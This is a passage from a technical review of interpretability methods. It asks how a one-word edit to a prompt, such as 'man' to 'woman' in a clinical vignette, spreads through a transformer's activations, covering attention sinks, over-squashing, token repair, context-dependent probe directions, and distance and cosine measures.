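The derivative also describes only very small changes to a vector, but swapping "man" for "woman" replaces one embedding with another some distance away. For an actual edit, running both prompts and measuring the difference is easier than computing a bound.

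### One word changed in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues did this for one edit, changing "greatest" to "best" in the second sentence of a six-sentence text about Shakespeare. They chose a small edit that kept the number of tokens the same. They then ran both versions through Gemma 7B, with and without the beginning-of-sequence token, and compared the activations throughout the model. Their figure shows that the edit affected the activations much more without that token.

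The result agrees with the bound, but it comes from one edit to one text in one model. The edit also substitutes a near-synonym, which is closer to a null edit than to an attempt to change a particular feature. The experiment measures how a harmless rewording spreads, so it does not show that a sink would stop a change of gender from reaching the read-out position.

Removing the token may also damage the model. In the same paper, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters, some of them with the beginning-of-sequence token always in first place. When they removed the token from a model trained this way, the share of heads with a sink fell from 90.84% to 0.05%, but the validation loss, which measures prediction error, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma 7B reacts similarly, part of the larger spread may come from this damage rather than from the missing sink.

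A better test would weaken the sink without breaking the model, and would use many edits. One candidate is the intervention in *BOS Summary* (2026), which changes the state at the beginning-of-sequence token in a single layer. Later layers then attend less to that token and more to the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention to the token fell by only 2 percentage points, and the model's average score on the paper's tasks improved.

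### How common sinks are in Llama 3.1

Barbero and colleagues ran 170 texts through three Llama 3.1 models and looked at the first 64 tokens of each text. They counted a head as having a sink if its attention to the first token averaged more than 0.8. By this measure, 78.29% of the 16,128 heads in the 405-billion-parameter model had a sink, compared with 73.49% in the 70-billion model and 45.97% in the 8-billion model.

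The paper also states that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to the largest model goes to the first token. The count of heads measures something different and does not establish this. If 78% of heads give the first token a weight of at least 0.8, its average weight over all heads could be as low as 0.63.

The number of heads counted as having a sink depends heavily on the threshold. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.3 and finds a sink in 93.69% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about twice the share that Barbero and colleagues report for this model.

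A head that gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token has 0.2 left for all the others, or about 0.003 each if split equally among 63 tokens. Heads do not split it equally, though, and a head that attends mostly to the sink on average may still attend elsewhere whenever a particular kind of word appears. For example, a head that tracks the gender of the person under discussion might attend to the sink at most positions and to "man" at the few where gender matters. The share of heads with a sink therefore implies that most token changes will have little effect through most heads, but it does not show whether a given edit is one of those changes.

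Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn sinks because deep networks would otherwise mix information from different tokens until their vectors became too similar. If so, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama measurements fit the first prediction. To test the second, they trained small models on the same amount of text at different context lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens and many at longer lengths. Both results also fit other explanations of why sinks form.

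### Over-squashing and the position of the edit

The 2025 bound extends one that Barbero, Banino and colleagues published for single-head models in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024). They took the term over-squashing from research on graph neural networks, which pass information between the nodes of a network. The term describes what happens when information from many nodes has to fit into one fixed-size vector. In a language model, that is the vector at the last position. Lee, in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), notes that researchers on graph networks regard such bounds as the most faithful measure of over-squashing but almost never compute them, because doing so takes too much computation at scale.

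The path sum favors early tokens. The last token has only one path to its own final state, which stays at the same position through every layer, and the number of paths grows quickly with a token's distance from the end. In the 2024 paper, Barbero and colleagues connect this with a failure of Google's Gemini 1.5. They asked the model for the last digit of a sequence of ones that ended in a zero, and for the first digit of a sequence that began with a zero and continued with ones. The model did considerably better on the first digit. When asked for the last digit, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. This result fits the theory, but an experiment on outputs cannot show that over-squashing was the cause.

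Early words have more paths, but a later position also divides its attention among more tokens. Barbero and colleagues mention that models often find information near the end of a prompt easily, which they attribute to a preference for recent text learned in training. So having more paths is not enough reason to put an edit near the start of a prompt, and how these influences balance in a particular model has to be measured.

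Barbero and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the attention weights are the same in every layer and the number of layers grows without limit. Under some further assumptions about normalisation, the last position then depends only on the first token. The three-token example shows this tendency. In a one-head model with L layers, the path sums from all positions to the read-out token add up to 2^L. With the sink, the edited token accounts for 5.75% of this total after two layers and less than a millionth after 32. Without the sink, the edited token is the first token and accounts for 99.99% after 32 layers. Real models do not use the same attention weights in every layer, and Barbero and colleagues regard the case as degenerate.

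### Representational collapse

The 2024 paper also proves that some pairs of prompts produce almost the same final vector. In each pair, the second prompt is the first with its last token repeated once, for example a long text ending in "1" and the same text ending in "1 1". If all vectors stay within fixed limits and the influence of position information fades to zero with distance, the difference between the two final vectors approaches zero as the shared text gets longer. Barbero and colleagues call this representational collapse.

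Both final positions start from the same vector, because both hold the same token. They also attend to the same earlier text, which has identical activations in the two prompts. The extra token can make the final positions differ only through the attention it receives. If attention scores lie between −B and B, none of n tokens can receive more than e^(2B)/n of the attention, a limit that approaches zero as n grows. The same argument applies in each later layer.

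The proof shows only that the vectors become close, not equal. The injectivity theorem implies that they almost certainly stay different in exact arithmetic, but rounding can remove the remaining difference, as Guo and colleagues proved for long runs of one token.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B. They asked the model to count the 1s in a sequence of 1s, and compared the last-layer vectors for two sequences, one of which had an extra 1. At about 50 digits, the difference was already near the limit of machine precision. With random digits that ended in either one or two 1s, the difference still shrank with length, but more slowly. When they asked the model to copy a long string of 1s, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

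An edit in the middle of an ordinary prompt differs from the theorem's case, where the repeated token comes at the end and all the shared text therefore has the same activations in both prompts. Changing "man" to "woman" can alter the activations at every later token, and "is" can pick up the difference from any of them. The limit on attention is also weak at ordinary prompt lengths. With B = 5, e^(2B) is about 22,000, so the limit does not constrain attention in prompts shorter than about 22,000 tokens.

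Length alone does not make a model's representations of two prompts converge either. Barbero and colleagues compare the attention scores 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 0, 1, 0, 1, … and show that the total difference between the resulting weights stays at about 0.92, out of a maximum of 2, however long the sequences are. The theorem, like the result on rounding, therefore gives no reason to expect that changing a word in the vignette will leave the final vector unchanged.

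### Sinks without a beginning-of-sequence token

Removing the beginning-of-sequence token, as in the Gemma experiment, does not remove sinks from every model. Peng and colleagues tried it on several other models. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the share of heads with a sink fell from 87.45% to 1.87%. Prediction error also fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, so the removal did not damage this model as it had the one Barbero and colleagues tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the word that now came first became the sink, and the share of heads with a sink fell only from 93.69% to 89.40% and hardly changed from the third layer onwards.

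Their explanation is that the first position can attend only to itself. Every other position averages several value vectors, which shortens the result, while the first position passes on a single vector at full length. The model's first two layers detect this difference and turn the state at the first position into a very long vector with a nearly fixed direction. Mistral's training limited attention to a sliding window of recent tokens, so the first token was often outside that window. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model therefore never learned to use the position itself.

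*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an intervention. Forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself raised the share of heads in Llama-3.2-3B that treated it as a sink from 0.12% to 74.24%. The effect appeared in all five models tested but was weak in Mistral. The sink in GPT-2 arises differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces it to three components, each absent from some other models that have sinks, and concludes that no single mechanism explains all sinks.

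This matters most when the edited word comes first. Some models, including Qwen and Pythia, have no beginning-of-sequence token, so the first word of the text can be the sink. It then receives a lot of attention, but after two layers its vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the word is. Information about an edit to that word therefore probably has to move to other positions in the earliest layers. This is an inference from measurements by Peng and colleagues, who did not test edits.

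### Sinks after the edited word

The worked example also assumes that the sink comes before the edited word. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes additional sinks that form at later tokens. A sink after "man" can attend to that word, and if the sink picks up information about the edit, every position that attends to the sink can receive that information.

Whether a sink passes on information depends on its value vector. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process images. Some had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, so a head attending to them added almost nothing. Others had value vectors of normal length and added much the same vector to every position that attended to them. Image models have no causal mask, so the proportions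 of the two kinds may differ in language models. Before assuming that a sink blocks an edit, a researcher should check the sink's position and the length of its value vector.

### Gated and hybrid models

Some newer models use gated attention, which gives heads another way to do nothing. The model multiplies each head's output by numbers computed from the input, and if these are close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, report the published result for a 15-billion-parameter model, in which gating reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Their own models, with only about a million parameters, did not reproduce this. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also finds that gated models develop much less first-token attention during training than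 models without gates. Kiya and colleagues name Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss as recent designs that respond to the problem.

A model without a sink can weaken a token change as much as a model with one. Take the three-token example without the sink and multiply the output of each head by a gate of 0.2. The edited token's contribution to itself falls from 1.0 to 0.2, and the read-out token's two contributions fall from 0.5 to 0.1. These are the same numbers as with the sink, so the path sum is again 0.23, but the attention weights no longer show the weakening. Researchers computing path sums in a gated model therefore have to multiply the weights by the gates, and low attention to the first token is no evidence that edits spread easily.

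The bound does not apply in this form to models that replace most of their attention layers with other kinds of layers. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Such a layer keeps a summary of the text so far in a fixed-size matrix and has no separate weight for each earlier token. At each new token, it shrinks the matrix's old contents slightly and adds to them. In the simplified version that Rizwan and colleagues tested, an entry that shrinks by 5% per token retains about 8% of its size after 50 tokens, roughly the distance from "man" to "is". The other 24 layers still let "is" attend to "man" directly. Rizwan and colleagues note that Kimi K3's developers report benchmark scores but no measurements of attention sinks.

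## Observations of representations: edits that change the activations but not the intended feature

An edit can change the vector at the last position of a prompt and still leave the model's representation of the patient's gender almost unchanged. Other words may carry the same information, the model may reconstruct the word that the researcher corrupted, or the surrounding text may override the new word's usual meaning. The representation may also have changed in a way that the target direction does not capture.

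### Redundant cues

In the vignette, changing only "man" leaves four male pronouns in place. Suppose, for illustration, the model treats all five gendered words as independent evidence, and each multiplies the odds of its gender by 10. The original text gives odds of 100,000 to 1 that the patient is male. Replacing "man" with "woman" still leaves odds of 1,000 to 1, because the new word cancels only one of the four pronouns.

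The edit lowers the probability that the patient is male only from 0.99999 to 0.999. The base-10 log-odds fall from 5 to 3, and would be −5 if all five words were female. So the edit moves the representation at "is" by about 0.1% of the distance between a male and a female patient if the representation follows the probability, and by 20% if it follows the log-odds. Real models may not weigh the cues equally, so the shift has to be measured in each model. A search for gendered words will also miss some cues that reveal the patient's gender, such as an earlier prostate operation.

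In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a small 10-layer transformer without MLPs on arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, which are extremely redundant because a few neighbouring numbers are enough to work out the rest. They blanked out or replaced some of the numbers and asked for the next one. The model was not trained on corrupted sequences, but its accuracy fell to 50% only when they corrupted 40% of the numbers. When it answered correctly, the cosine similarity between its last-position state and the state for the intact sequence stayed at about 0.95 in all layers. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the final layer.

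Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.95 are √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32 of their length apart, so this is a bigger change than it sounds. The damage clearly changed the activations, even though the answer stayed the same.

Garg and Beck also tested five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, common-sense questions and reading comprehension. They deleted words, replaced them with function words, shuffled letters or inserted irrelevant sentences, but protected the words needed for the answer. From the earliest layers on, a linear probe could tell damaged prompts from intact ones with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00. (The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random damaged prompt higher than a random intact one. Guessing gives 0.5.) The models still often answered the damaged prompts correctly. With milder damage, the cosine similarity between the activations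 for the damaged and intact prompts was often about the same whether the model answered correctly or not. Overall similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit changed the information that matters for the task.

These experiments mostly remove information, whereas "woman" contradicts the pronouns, and a contradiction may have a larger effect than missing information. Changing all five words, as Yang and colleagues did in their full swap, avoids the contradiction. But it changes more tokens, so more of the total change in activations may be unrelated to gender.

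### Repair of split words

A researcher might try to weaken a cue by misspelling it instead of replacing it. The tokenizer usually has no token for the misspelt word, so it splits the word into pieces, but language models can often recover the original word from those pieces.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that normally have a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They gave Llama2-7B each split word after 100 tokens of its original context. At each layer, they took the vector at the last piece and found the closest entry in the model's table of token embeddings. Around layer 15 of 32, the closest entry was the intact word for more than 80% of the words, and 93.2% matched in at least one layer. They also made spelling errors by swapping two neighbouring letters or by deleting or inserting one. For these misspelled words, the closest entry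 was the correct word only about 40% of the time at the best layer, and 66% matched in at least one layer.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) compares the repaired vectors for words split in two with the vectors for the intact words at layer 30, near the end of the same model. In the fifth of splits that the model repaired best, the average cosine similarity was 0.97, and the most likely next token was the same as after the intact word in 78% of cases. In the worst fifth, the cosine similarity was 0.65 and the next token matched in 24% of cases.

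The outcome can depend entirely on where the split falls. One of their examples is the word "gender":

| Input | Cosine with the intact word | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| gender | – | comma, "and", "equality" |
| g + ender | 0.98 | comma, hyphen, "equality" |
| ge + nder | 0.36 | "8", "k", hyphen |

They chose this word because its two splits differ so much, so it isn't typical. But it shows that one way of splitting a word can be harmless and another destructive, even when the letters are exactly the same.

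Busigin and Pinter traced the repair by activation patching. They took pairs of splits with the same last piece, such as "po" + "or", which the model repairs well, and "err" + "or", which it repairs badly. Inserting the layer 1 attention output (counting from 0) from the good split into the run of the bad one moved the final state 53% of the way towards the state for "poor". The MLP then combines this signal with the last piece. Some of this exchange between neighbouring tokens happens in any text, but on a measure that works for both cases, the same intervention closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and only 6.2% for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

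The state closed 80% of the gap after layer 2 for words split into two pieces, and after layer 6 for words split into six. In the other models Busigin and Pinter tested, the number of layers needed depended on how the model encodes position. For two-piece words, models with rotary embeddings needed 1 to 5 layers, and models with learned position vectors needed 5 to 10.

These depths do not conflict with the peak at layer 15 that Kaplan and colleagues found, because they checked when the state itself looks like the intact word's embedding, while Busigin and Pinter checked when it contains enough information for the later layers to recover the intact word. The early depths matter more for a researcher, because a measurement at the misspelt word in the first layers can show a large effect that has mostly disappeared a few layers later.

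### Repair of misspelt words, and the role of context

Unlike real spelling errors, artificial splits keep every letter in order. *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama models of 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters on words of at least ten letters with their inner letters scrambled. When a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, the paper describes the repair by the final layer as nearly perfect. When all of them were scrambled, the cosine similarity with the intact word reached only about 0.5. The paper also reports a 30% gap between the two conditions, which would place the lightly scrambled words at 0.7 to 0.8, so "nearly perfect" is probably generous. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the similarity of heavily scrambled words rose at first and then fell in later layers.

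Wei and colleagues also replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores. This hardly affected the repair, even for fully scrambled words, where one would expect context to help most. In their experiments, the models rebuilt a damaged word mainly from its own letters.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give context a larger role in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They asked models to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan", and used only definitions that the model got right without typos. One wrong character in an important word lowered accuracy from 100% to 86% in Gemma 2 2B and to 95% in the 27B version. Many of the neurons that were more active on misspelt words than on correct or merely split ones were in the middle layers. The researchers connect these neurons with the use of wider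 context, but they base this on earlier research into what middle layers do. The neurons are not specific to repairing typos, because switching them off in the 2B model lowered accuracy on correct definitions to 84%, as well as lowering it on misspelt ones to 73%.

The two results can both be right, because Wei and colleagues measured the state at the damaged word and Tsuji and colleagues measured the answer. The model's representation of the word may stay only partly repaired while later positions get the missing information from elsewhere in the prompt. Repair can also fail. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that typing errors in Korean consistently lowered accuracy.

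None of this repair should happen to "woman", which is an intact word. The model also cannot use the pronouns to turn it back into "man" at the noun's own position, because they come later and the causal mask hides them. Only "A 58-year-old" comes before the noun, so any correction in favour of a male patient has to happen at later positions. If the vignette began "He is a 58-year-old woman", the model could already use the pronoun at the noun.

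### When the surrounding text overrides a word

In the examples so far, the researcher changed or damaged one cue and left others alone. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) changed every mention of the target. They started from 203 questions about whether one medical treatment works better than another, each with reports of the relevant clinical trials. They used GPT-5-mini to replace the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated treatment, an everyday object or a poison. The nine models they tested mostly accepted the altered evidence and answered as if the treatment were real.

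Mo and colleagues examined the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one replacement, "toaster". They trained a logistic regression probe to tell everyday objects from medical treatments, using 50 terms of each kind. They gave the model each term on its own and took the final-layer vector at the term's last token. In cross-validation, the probe classified 95.2% of held-out terms correctly. They then applied it to the final-layer vector at the last token of every mention of "toaster" in the trial reports.

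The probe still classified the first mentions of "toaster" as an everyday object, but after about six mentions it consistently classified the word as a treatment. The cosine similarity with the first mention also changed a lot until about the sixth mention and little afterwards. The vectors for the original treatment barely changed and settled by the second mention. As a control, Mo and colleagues took random sentences from trial reports, matched the length of the real evidence, and replaced nouns spread evenly through the text with "toaster". In this text, "toaster" did not shift fully to the treatment side, so medical language alone does not explain the result.

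The edit should have made the treatment absurd, but this effect weakened as the text went on. The trial reports still described patients, comparison groups and outcomes, which all imply that the edited word names a treatment. Overriding is in this respect an extreme form of redundancy, in which the remaining cues change how the model represents the edited word itself.

This case study covers one word in one model, so it can show that this happens but not how often. A vignette that says "woman" once also has far less opportunity to redefine the word. The choice of layer is also a problem. Busigin and Pinter avoided the final layer because the model reshapes its state there to predict the next token. After several trial sentences about "toaster", the model probably predicts the kind of words that follow a drug's name. The probe may have detected that prediction rather than a change in the model's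 representation of the word's meaning. The control does not rule this out, because random sentences don't establish a consistent pattern of words after "toaster".

Mo and colleagues also compared final-layer states for the original and the altered evidence. The average cosine similarity was 0.94 or 0.95 for all four kinds of replacement, whether the new name was a made-up word or a poison. They conclude that the model was not sensitive to the difference. But as with the arithmetic sequences, states with a cosine similarity of 0.95 can still differ considerably, and the average does not show whether that difference reflects the treatment's plausibility.

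### Target directions that change with the context

The "toaster" probe was trained on isolated words, but Mo and colleagues used it inside long trial reports. This assumes that the same direction separates objects from treatments in both settings. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt such assumptions.

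They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer token. A logistic regression found the direction that best separated true answers from false ones. They summarise how well it works on a set of questions by a margin,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the true answer to question q and a⁻ the false one. A positive margin means that the direction still ranks true answers above false ones, and a negative margin means that it ranks them the other way round.

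In the first test, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model answers two questions wrongly on purpose. After this short exchange, the margin for new science questions was negative. A likely explanation is that the direction represented which answer the model was supposed to give, rather than truth itself. In ordinary prompts, the answer it is supposed to give is the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training examples, so that the new direction had to work in both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

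Even this direction failed in longer conversations, including one in which the model talked about being conscious and another in which it made claims about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The results were similar whether Gemma had produced the conversation or the researchers replayed a script. When two speakers argued for and against machine consciousness, the margin shifted back and forth with the speaker. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

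The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% without the conversation to 0% after it, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. So the probe registered a real change in the model, but anyone who took the direction as a measure of what is true regardless of context would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The study covers only a few conversations, most of them chosen to be dramatic, and doesn't estimate how much directions change in ordinary prompts.

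A gender direction fitted to short sentences such as "The patient is male" may therefore mismeasure the edit to the vignette. If gender varies along a somewhat different direction at "is", after several sentences of medical history, the measurement will understate the change. If the two directions are at right angles, it will show no change, and if they are opposite, it will show a change towards "male" when the model's representation has moved towards "female".

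Whether a direction transfers also depends on the layer. Busigin and Pinter fitted a direction on isolated words to separate well repaired words from badly repaired ones. At layer 2, it worked almost as well on words inside Wikipedia sentences (AUC 0.91) as on isolated words (0.94). In deeper layers, where the vector contains more information from the surrounding text, it did much worse than a direction fitted in context. A probe trained on isolated words and applied to the final layer, as in the "toaster" study, is therefore particularly likely to be unreliable for words in context.

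It is safer to fit the direction on other vignettes of the same form, at the same read-out position, and to confirm that it separates male from female patients in vignettes not used for fitting. But if the gendered words agree in all of these vignettes, the edited one, where "woman" is followed by "He", is still unlike any of them, so the direction may be unreliable for this text even if it is reliable for consistent vignettes about patients of either gender.

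### What probes cannot show

A probe can show that a property is readable from the activations, but not that the model uses it, as Laubrock's results on true and false statements illustrate. The same caution applies to the "toaster" example, because Mo and colleagues did not test whether the answers depended on the shift that their probe detected.

A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest. Garg and Beck trained a probe on the first-layer state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would fail on a damaged input, and it reached an average AUC of 0.78. But some prompts were more damaged than others, and heavier damage causes more failures. In another analysis, Garg and Beck note that a probe trained on mixed levels of damage can succeed just by detecting the level, so they trained a separate probe for each level.

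Small training sets are another risk. The "toaster" probe had 100 training examples, each with several thousand coordinates. With that many coordinates, a linear probe can usually separate 100 examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so only its accuracy on examples outside the training set is informative.

If a probe finds no change, the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at another layer or position.

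To find out whether the model uses a representation, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Busigin and Pinter did this for their measure of repair. They took the attention output from one split word, such as "po" + "or", and inserted it into a run on another, such as "err" + "or". This raised the share of runs that predicted the same next token as the intact first word ("poor" in this example) from 3.5% to 27.6%. Inserting the attention output from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%.

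## Measurement: comparing an edit with other token changes

Suppose changing "man" to "woman" moves the vector at "is" by 6% of its length. To judge that number, a researcher needs to know how far other words in the same place would have moved the vector, and how much of the movement has to do with gender.

### Relative distance

Let h be the vector at some layer and position in the original prompt, h′ the vector at the corresponding place in the edited prompt, and Δh = h′ − h. The simplest measure of size is the relative distance

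r = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖.

Dividing by the length of h makes layers roughly comparable.

*Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (Luick, 2024) measured ‖h′ − h‖ at every layer and position after slightly shortening one token's starting vector. In three models, this distance grew in proportion to the change when the change was small (below about 10% in Gemma-2-2B). Swapping a word is a larger change, so this proportionality may not hold.

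A few very large coordinates can make r misleadingly small. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports coordinates more than 15 times as large as the layer's median in every model examined, for example 10 of 768 in GPT-2 and 14 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Their values barely change from token to token, so they add a lot to ‖h‖ and little to ‖h′ − h‖.

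Relative distance also does not measure direction. Two edits with r = 0.06 can move the vector in unrelated directions, and the model may react strongly to one and hardly at all to the other. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes models as robust to small changes in their activations but more sensitive along some directions than others.

### Cosine similarity and the shared component

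Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors:

cos(h, h′) = h · h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖).

Cosine similarity misses changes in length. This may not matter much, since a post by Guda on the forum LessWrong reports that the lengths of residual-stream vectors vary very little. A bigger drawback is that cosine similarity barely changes when the vector moves slightly. If h and h′ are equally long, it equals 1 − r²/2, where r is the relative distance. Relative distances of 0.06 and 0.11 therefore give cosines of 0.998 and 0.994, which look almost the same even though one edit moved the vector nearly twice as far as the other. Luick observed in practice that doubling a small change doubled the distance but quadrupled 1 − cos.

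Raw cosines are also high because the activations in a layer often have a large component in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every vector consists of a shared part of length 90 and an individual part of length 43.6 at right angles to it, which makes a total length of 100. Now take two unrelated prompts whose individual parts are at right angles to each other. Only the shared part contributes to their dot product, so

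cos = 90² / 100² = 0.81.

If the shared part has length M and each individual part has length D, two unrelated vectors have a cosine of M² / (M² + D²). Without the shared part, the cosine would be 0.

Adler and colleagues measured both lengths for the average vectors of common tokens. The last column below applies the formula to their values:

| Model and layer | Shared part (M) | Typical distance from it (D) | Raw cosine of unrelated vectors |
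|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 of 12 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, last layer | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2, layer 13 of 26 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2, last layer | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.70 |

Individual activations differ more than these averages do, so their cosines should be lower. But the table shows how much of a high cosine can come from the shared part.

Activations for different prompts are much more similar in some models than in others. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports average cosines between different prompts of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 for a Pythia model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studied Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The final summaries of ten sentences on subjects such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza had an average cosine of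 0.9999. The cosine of 0.95 that Mo and colleagues found between original and altered medical evidence is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's value for unrelated texts.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) checks for a shared component with two measures. The first is the average cosine between the vectors of randomly paired inputs. The second is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors, which is close to 1 if most vectors point the same way. In the invented example, the first measure is 0.81 and the second is 0.9.

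The remedy is to subtract the mean activation m, taken over many reference prompts at the same layer and position, before computing the cosine:

cos_c(h, h′) = (h − m) · (h′ − m) / (‖h − m‖ ‖h′ − m‖).

In the example, an edit that moves the vector by 6 units without changing its length or its shared part has a raw cosine of 0.998 and a centred cosine of 0.991. Centring removes the shared part, but the cosine still changes little when the edit is small. The centred cosine also depends on the reference prompts. If they are all chest-pain vignettes, the mean includes everything those vignettes have in common, and subtracting it leaves mainly the differences between patients. A mean over general web text removes less of what the vignettes share, so the centred cosine will usually be higher.

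Distance doesn't have this problem, because m cancels in h′ − h. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives this as an advantage of its distance-based measure. The shared part still affects r through ‖h‖, so it is also useful to divide by the typical distance between unrelated prompts instead. In the example, that distance is √2 × 43.6, or about 62 units, so the edit moves the vector about a tenth as far as switching to an unrelated prompt would.

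### Distance scaled by ordinary variation

A shift of 2 units is large in a direction where activations rarely vary by more than 1, and small where they vary by 50. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D = √(Δhᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δh),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations over many reference prompts. In effect, it measures movement along each principal direction in standard deviations and then combines the results. A simpler version divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) recommends this after finding that between one and five coordinates accounted for most of the variation in similarity scores in the models it tested.

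The rescaling can be large. For a network trained on images of digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports variances from 0.015 to 36.6 along the principal directions. A movement of one unit is therefore 0.17 standard deviations in the most variable direction and 8.2 in the least variable one.

This makes the measure sensitive to directions that may carry little meaning. According to *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026), the scaled length of an embedding mostly reflects how much of it lies outside the directions that carry the semantic content. The high-variance directions that the measure discounts can also affect the output. When Guda scrambled a few of them at every step while models continued a story, the first generated word changed for 64% of prompts. Scrambling 12 random directions in the same way left the text unchanged for more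 than 20 tokens on average.

Σ is also hard to estimate. For vectors with 4,096 coordinates, it has no inverse unless the reference set contains at least 4,097 prompts, and a stable estimate takes many more. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) gives a version that uses only the k directions with the largest variance:

D_k = √(Σ (u_i · Δh)² / λ_i), summed over i = 1 to k,

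where u_i is the i-th principal direction and λ_i the variance along it. This needs less data, but it ignores any change outside those k directions, and gender may be partly represented there.

A researcher also cannot interpret D² by looking it up in a statistical table. D² would follow a chi-squared distribution if the activations were normally distributed, but *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* tested thresholds based on that assumption and found them wrong by a factor of 10³¹. Comparing D² with the distances that other edits produce in the same model avoids the assumption.

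### Movement along the target direction

All these measures give the size of a change but not its relation to gender. For that, the researcher collects vignettes about female and male patients, averages the activations of each group at the read-out position, and takes the difference between the two class means:

g = μ_female − μ_male.

The edit's movement as a share of this gap is

s = (Δh · g) / ‖g‖².

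If s = 1, the edit moved the activation along the target direction by the average distance between the activations for male and female patients. If s = 0, the activation didn't move along that direction, and if s is negative, it moved towards "male".

The vignettes determine what g measures. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) builds such a direction from pairs of sentences that differ only in the word for the concept, and varies their grammar and subject so that the direction does not depend on one type of sentence. The two clinical vignettes in each pair should differ in every gendered word that refers to the patient, and the complaints and the wording before the final phrase should vary from pair to pair.

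As with a probe, the researcher has to check the direction on new vignettes, because it can fit noise. If the differences within 50 pairs of 4,096-dimensional vectors are independent random noise, all 50 pairs will still appear to shift along the average difference, by about √(4,096/50) ≈ 9 standard deviations. Real activations vary in fewer independent directions, so the spurious shift is usually smaller. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the labels of their two kinds of prompt to see how much separation arises by chance. For a mean-difference direction, this control is only fair if the researcher recomputes the direction after each shuffle.

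The measure misses any change in gender information that lies outside g. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes classes that overlap considerably along the line between their means but can be separated fairly well by another linear classifier. For such a feature, s can be near zero even when the representation has changed.

A large s is not conclusive either, because g may contain other differences between the groups. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) dealt with a similar problem by subtracting an unwanted component from its direction:

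g⊥ = g − (g · a)a,

where a is a unit vector for the unwanted feature. In the vignette, a could be the direction in which texts with clashing nouns and pronouns differ from consistent ones. This removes only one linear component, and *Task Context* notes that information about the unwanted feature can remain in other forms.

To see whether movement along g is special, the researcher can compare it with movement along directions unrelated to gender. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction* builds such controls from the differences between randomly paired activations, so they resemble the target direction in everything but meaning.

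### Where to measure

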